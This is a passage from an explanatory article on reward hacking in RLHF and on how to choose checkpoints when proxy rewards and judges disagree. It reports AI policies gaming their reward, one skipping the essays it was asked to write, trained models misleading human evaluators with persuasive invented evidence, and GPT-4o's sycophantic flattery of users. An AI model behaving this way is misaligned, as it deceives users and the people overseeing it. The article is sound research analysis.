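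The small judges plausibly learned the gold judge's errors along with its skill by imitating it, so outputs that misled them also misled the gold judge. The other judges made errors that the gold judge did not share, so the gold judge could detect policies that exploited them. Imitation may also have removed the small judges' own errors, leaving policies only strategies that also work on the gold judge. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

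Under either explanation, the gold judge becomes less useful as a check as the training judge copies it more closely. With a perfect copy, the proxy and gold curves would be identical however bad the responses became, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the responses are good. GPT-4.1's verdicts also show that testing with a judge that took no part in training may not be enough, although GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI and may have more in common than two models from different companies.

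Reasoning judges led to higher gold scores than non-reasoning ones, which is why Liu and colleagues describe them as more effective. But the gold judge could detect the failure of the policies trained with non-reasoning judges, while the Llama policy's failure became obvious only when people read its responses.

### Can people be misled too?

People noticed the problem in Liu and colleagues' experiment because a missing essay is easy to spot. A wrong answer with a persuasive argument is harder to spot. A policy that learns to exploit a reward model may also learn to exploit the weaknesses of the people whose choices the reward model learned from.

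Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems, both of which have known right answers. For the questions, they trained one policy against a reward model based on general chat preferences and another against a reward model based on human evaluations of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests that people tend to write.

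The researchers then paid 35 people to judge answers to the questions and 10 students to judge the programs. Each evaluator had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program and earned more for correct judgements. Human approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns below show how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer on problems the policy got wrong both before and after training.

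| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the policy was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs after training than before, so carelessness does not explain the result. A few gullible people were not responsible either, because the error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every experiment. The trained policies made their wrong answers more consistent and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote.

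The time limit probably made a large difference. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators could see the passage but didn't have enough time to check an argument against all of it.

#### A problem with the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these experiments. The code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages. The policy usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, which left little to reward besides persuasive argument.

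In a repeat of the experiment with the general reward model, both the policy and the reward model received the full passages. The repeat also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and no reward hacking was found.

The researchers had used a newer model as well as restoring the missing information, so they ran another version with the newer model and the original restrictions on what the policy and reward model could see. Accuracy stayed near chance. They again found no reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rises. This version therefore does not rule out Wen and colleagues' main finding, that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same.

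Nobody has repeated the human evaluations, and the programming experiment has had only a partial check. About 30% of the programming problems exceeded the prompt length limit, so truncation was less severe there than for the passages. Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

The original study is still good evidence that policies can mislead people who are trying to be accurate. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such policies because, as Chandna and colleagues point out, a developer would normally make sure that both models had enough information to learn the task.

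#### What users like

The clearest case from a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. One of several changes in the update was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

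Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. Users' approval had helped train the model and then helped decide whether it was ready, so the trial was poorly suited to showing that users approve of some things that are bad for them. OpenAI believes the combination of changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not report how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data alone.

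More recent experiments suggest that a model can lose some approval by being accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to create several versions of it. When simulated users repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, a version that put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly flattering version.

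In two studies with about 200 people each, participants discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and as less trustworthy than the model without special instructions. The lower respect and satisfaction ratings may reflect a different standard, since an assistant can be right and still unpleasant to talk to. The trust rating looks more like a mistake, but these participants had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy, because the policy questions were matters of opinion and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

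Human preference data contain less bias towards flattery than these cases might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons and found that people only slightly preferred responses that validated the user. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a correct factual claim. This weakens the theory that models flatter users because human raters generally reward flattery. Even a small bias can still be harmful, because training can amplify it if agreeing with the user is an easy way to earn a slightly higher score.

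## How should a model be chosen when the two disagree?

A developer can run a small judge evaluation on every saved checkpoint to pick two or three candidates, then choose between them with a larger, more careful comparison.

### Narrowing the field

Checkpoints are easy to save during training, but recreating one later means repeating the run. The developer does not need many. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, the gain changes slowly near its peak, so checkpoints at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 nats would include one within 2% of the best possible gain, as long as the peak lies in that range. The reference model should also be a candidate, because judges without a rubric preferred it to the fully trained policy in the medical run at Scale AI.

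The next step is to score every checkpoint with a judge, then plot the judge's score and the proxy reward against KL divergence per response. KL is a better horizontal axis than training steps for comparing runs, since a higher learning rate changes the model more with each step. The plot shows whether the judge's score has fallen, which would be a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint, or whether there is only a plateau or a shortfall. If the reward comes from a rubric, the self-internalisation gap can partly distinguish these cases without a judge.

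### Comparing the finalists

The judge should then compare the finalists' responses to the same new prompts directly. Suppose one checkpoint beats a common opponent 60% of the time and another beats it 56% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the first would beat the second 54% of the time, which is 4 points above an even split. The difference between their win rates against the common opponent is also 4 points, but it has the sampling error of both rates, so it can take about twice as many prompts to detect. Comparing them through a common opponent also fails if the judge's preferences do not follow the formula.

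The judge should compare each pair of responses in both orders. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to compare summarisation policies on 1,000 prompts and counted a draw whenever swapping the order of the responses changed its preference. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first response produces only draws rather than a false winner.

Length needs a separate check, because some judges favour longer responses and others may favour shorter ones. Suppose the later checkpoint's response is clearly longer on 400 of 500 prompts and wins 62% of those, but wins only 45% of the 100 prompts where the lengths are similar. Its overall win rate is 58.6%, but much of its lead may come from length. The 45% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so a developer would need more prompts to rely on it.

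At least one judge should come from a different model family than the reward model and any model that labelled the training data. Pace and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 to label preferences and OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge the results, to avoid optimising for their own judge. They also trained a second judge on human comparisons kept out of the reward model's training data.

Finally, people should compare responses on a sample of the prompts where the reward model and the judge picked different responses, without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one. These prompts are the most useful for deciding which evaluator to trust. If readers agree with the judge on 35 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's share is 57% to 83%, which is enough to show that the judge is right more often than the reward model on such prompts.

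Human readers should also check some responses that both evaluators scored highly, because both can miss the same flaw. The Llama policy that avoided writing its essays got top scores from both the judge used to train it and the gold judge. If a flaw affects one in ten of the responses that both scored highly, reading 30 of them gives a 96% chance of seeing it at least once.

If there is still no clear winner among the finalists, the one with the lower KL divergence is the safer default. It has probably lost fewer of its earlier abilities, and stopping training too early usually does less harm than stopping too late.

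### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a checkpoint wins 54% of 500 comparisons, with no ties. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 49.6% to 58.4%, which includes 50%, so the checkpoint may be no better than its opponent.

The number of prompts needed to tell a true win rate w from 50% is approximately

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w)))² / (w − 0.5)².

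The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power).

| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 54% | 1,200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

Detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many prompts. With 500 prompts, a test would fail to detect a true win rate of 54% more than half the time.

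Ties reduce the number of prompts needed, because counting each tie as half a win lowers the variance of the scores. If 30% of comparisons are ties, detecting a 54% win rate takes about 860 prompts. Random judging errors increase the number needed. If the judge gives the wrong verdict at random on a quarter of prompts, a true win rate of 54% is measured as 52%, which takes 4,900 prompts to detect. More prompts can compensate for random errors, but if the judge is biased, they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong win rate.

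### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest judge score is best-of-n selection applied to checkpoints instead of responses. The judge's score becomes a proxy reward, so the chosen checkpoint will tend to be one the judge overrated.

Suppose 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as the reference model, and a judge compares each one with the reference on its own set of 500 prompts. The highest of the 20 win rates will average 54.2%, and there is a 40% chance that at least one checkpoint's 95% interval lies entirely above 50%. Checkpoints from one run resemble one another and usually answer the same prompts, so in practice the highest win rate is inflated by less than this, but it is still inflated.

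New prompts remove this kind of luck, so the winner's expected win rate on a fresh set in the example is 50%. But new prompts do not remove the judge's biases. Suppose the checkpoints' true win rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's bias towards each one varies independently by the same amount. Even with unlimited prompts, the winner of 20 checkpoints would appear 5.3 points better than the average checkpoint, but only 2.6 of those points would be real. The winner would keep its 5.3-point lead on new prompts under the same judge, but would lead by 2.6 points under a judge without that bias.

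The developer therefore needs to hold back a set of prompts and a judge until it has chosen a model, because they stay useful only while they play no part in the choice. A developer who dislikes the result, picks another checkpoint and tests again has started to select on the held-back judge as well.

### Does reward-model accuracy give a warning?

Training a policy with an unsuitable reward model wastes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to identify such reward models beforehand. The obvious way is to measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

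Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO nine times, using a different reward model each time to pick the preferred responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on human comparisons best predicted the votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, the main leaderboard for reward models at the time, correlated negatively with them. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the model they started from, although within the margin of error.

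With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures across many kinds of prompts, so the best predictor looks better than it is, for the same reason that the best of many checkpoints does.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. The researchers trained small T5 models to answer factual questions and suggested that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting. This evidence is weak, partly because the judges were other reward models with accuracies of about 70–78%, hardly higher than the best of those used in training. The researchers also searched a grid of reward models and training lengths for the best result. If ten reward models were equally useful, noise alone would make the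 best policy come from a model other than the most accurate one nine times out of ten.

Larger studies since then suggest that accuracy is more useful for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on picking the one correct response out of four for most prompts. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16. The researchers then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different model from the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model rather than reuse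 the model itself.

The study also reported each run's best intermediate checkpoint. This shows how good a policy each reward model can produce, but it hides any decline after the peak. Two reward models with equal results could still differ greatly in how soon they lead to over-optimisation.

Distribution shift is a likely reason for the gap between the two uses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark's responses can mislead when the policy's responses differ from them. In a small example from Pace and colleagues, adding comparisons of the policy's own responses to the training data lowered one reward model's accuracy on human comparisons from 70.9% to 69.5% but raised its best-of-64 win rate from 85.2% to 87.0%.

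#### The same accuracy, opposite results

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger discrepancy. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

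On one benchmark, the judge RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but give its bullet points as the reason, and a policy trained by that judge can learn to add bullet points. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of choices that were both correct and soundly explained correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. There were only a handful of policies, so one policy's collapse could account for much of that difference. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons against them.

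A judge can also be accurate but provide little training signal. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed test. But in each group examined late in training, it gave nearly the same score to all four responses, which left GRPO almost nothing to reinforce. Training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose scores varied more, produced a better policy. The check of score variation covered only eight groups per judge.

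*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure of a reward model because it counts every mistake equally. If a policy often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one, training can reinforce the mediocre answer first and then stall for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can speed up learning. The paper also proves that errors have little effect when they are on responses the starting policy rarely gives. However, those responses must be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so the proof offers little reassurance about a long run. Accuracy measures that account for how harmful errors are usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

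A benchmark can therefore rule out bad reward models, but short training runs are a better way to choose among the rest. *PoEM* (2026) suggests a possible shortcut: predicting the result of training on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. A combination of five policies, each trained on a smaller reward model from the same family, matched the full reward gain from training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was closer to the policy actually trained on that model than a second training run was. A developer could have a judge examine such a combination before doing the full training run. However, the method needs policies trained on similar rewards, and a judge still has to assess quality because matching the proxy reward doesn't show that the outputs are good.

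### Forecasting the gain from human ratings

In October 2026, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proposed a way to forecast how much human ratings will improve before any optimisation takes place. It needs a set of responses with proxy scores and at least two human ratings each. For a small KL divergence of K nats,

gain ≈ A√K + BK.

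A is √2 times the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. This is the small-change formula that follows from Bai and colleagues' argument. B corrects for the curve's bend. With Z for the proxy score in standard deviations from its average, and J for the human rating minus its average,

B = average of JZ² − ⅔ × (average of JZ) × (average of Z³).

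The first term is positive when responses with very high or very low proxy scores have above-average ratings. The second term adjusts for a lopsided distribution of proxy scores. If A is 0.8 and B is −0.5, the predicted gain at 0.1 nats is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in several collections of rated summaries, translations and stories. They then predicted the gain from giving more weight to high-scoring items among the other 70%. At 0.1 nats, the average error was 4% to 17% of the actual gain, compared with 5% to 24% using A alone. Some simpler curve-fitting methods did about as well.

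The forecast covers very light optimisation. The researchers mainly checked it up to 0.1 nats. Even best-of-2 uses 0.19 nats, and the summarisation policy that Stiennon and colleagues chose had drifted 14 nats. A negative B means gains are starting to slow, but it doesn't show where they turn into losses.

Training was also harder to predict than reweighting. In a small DPO experiment, with a separate reward model used in place of people, the policy achieved only about half the gain of ideal optimisation at the same KL. The forecast's average error was 0.017, compared with 0.021 for predicting no improvement. The method may help a developer decide whether a proxy is worth using at all, but it cannot replace judging checkpoints during training.

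### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a disagreement of this kind when it decided whether to release the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that engineers built many versions and kept the few with the highest scores on intelligence and safety tests. They gave these to some users in an A/B test, which compares how groups of users respond to different versions. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day when they used it.

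The doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measure of it to weigh against the A/B results. The company later described releasing the update as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

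Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models before release. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These changes seem sensible, but OpenAI did not say how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and one case cannot show how much weight such doubts deserve.

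Going back to an earlier version did not fully solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the replacement, a late-March version called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.
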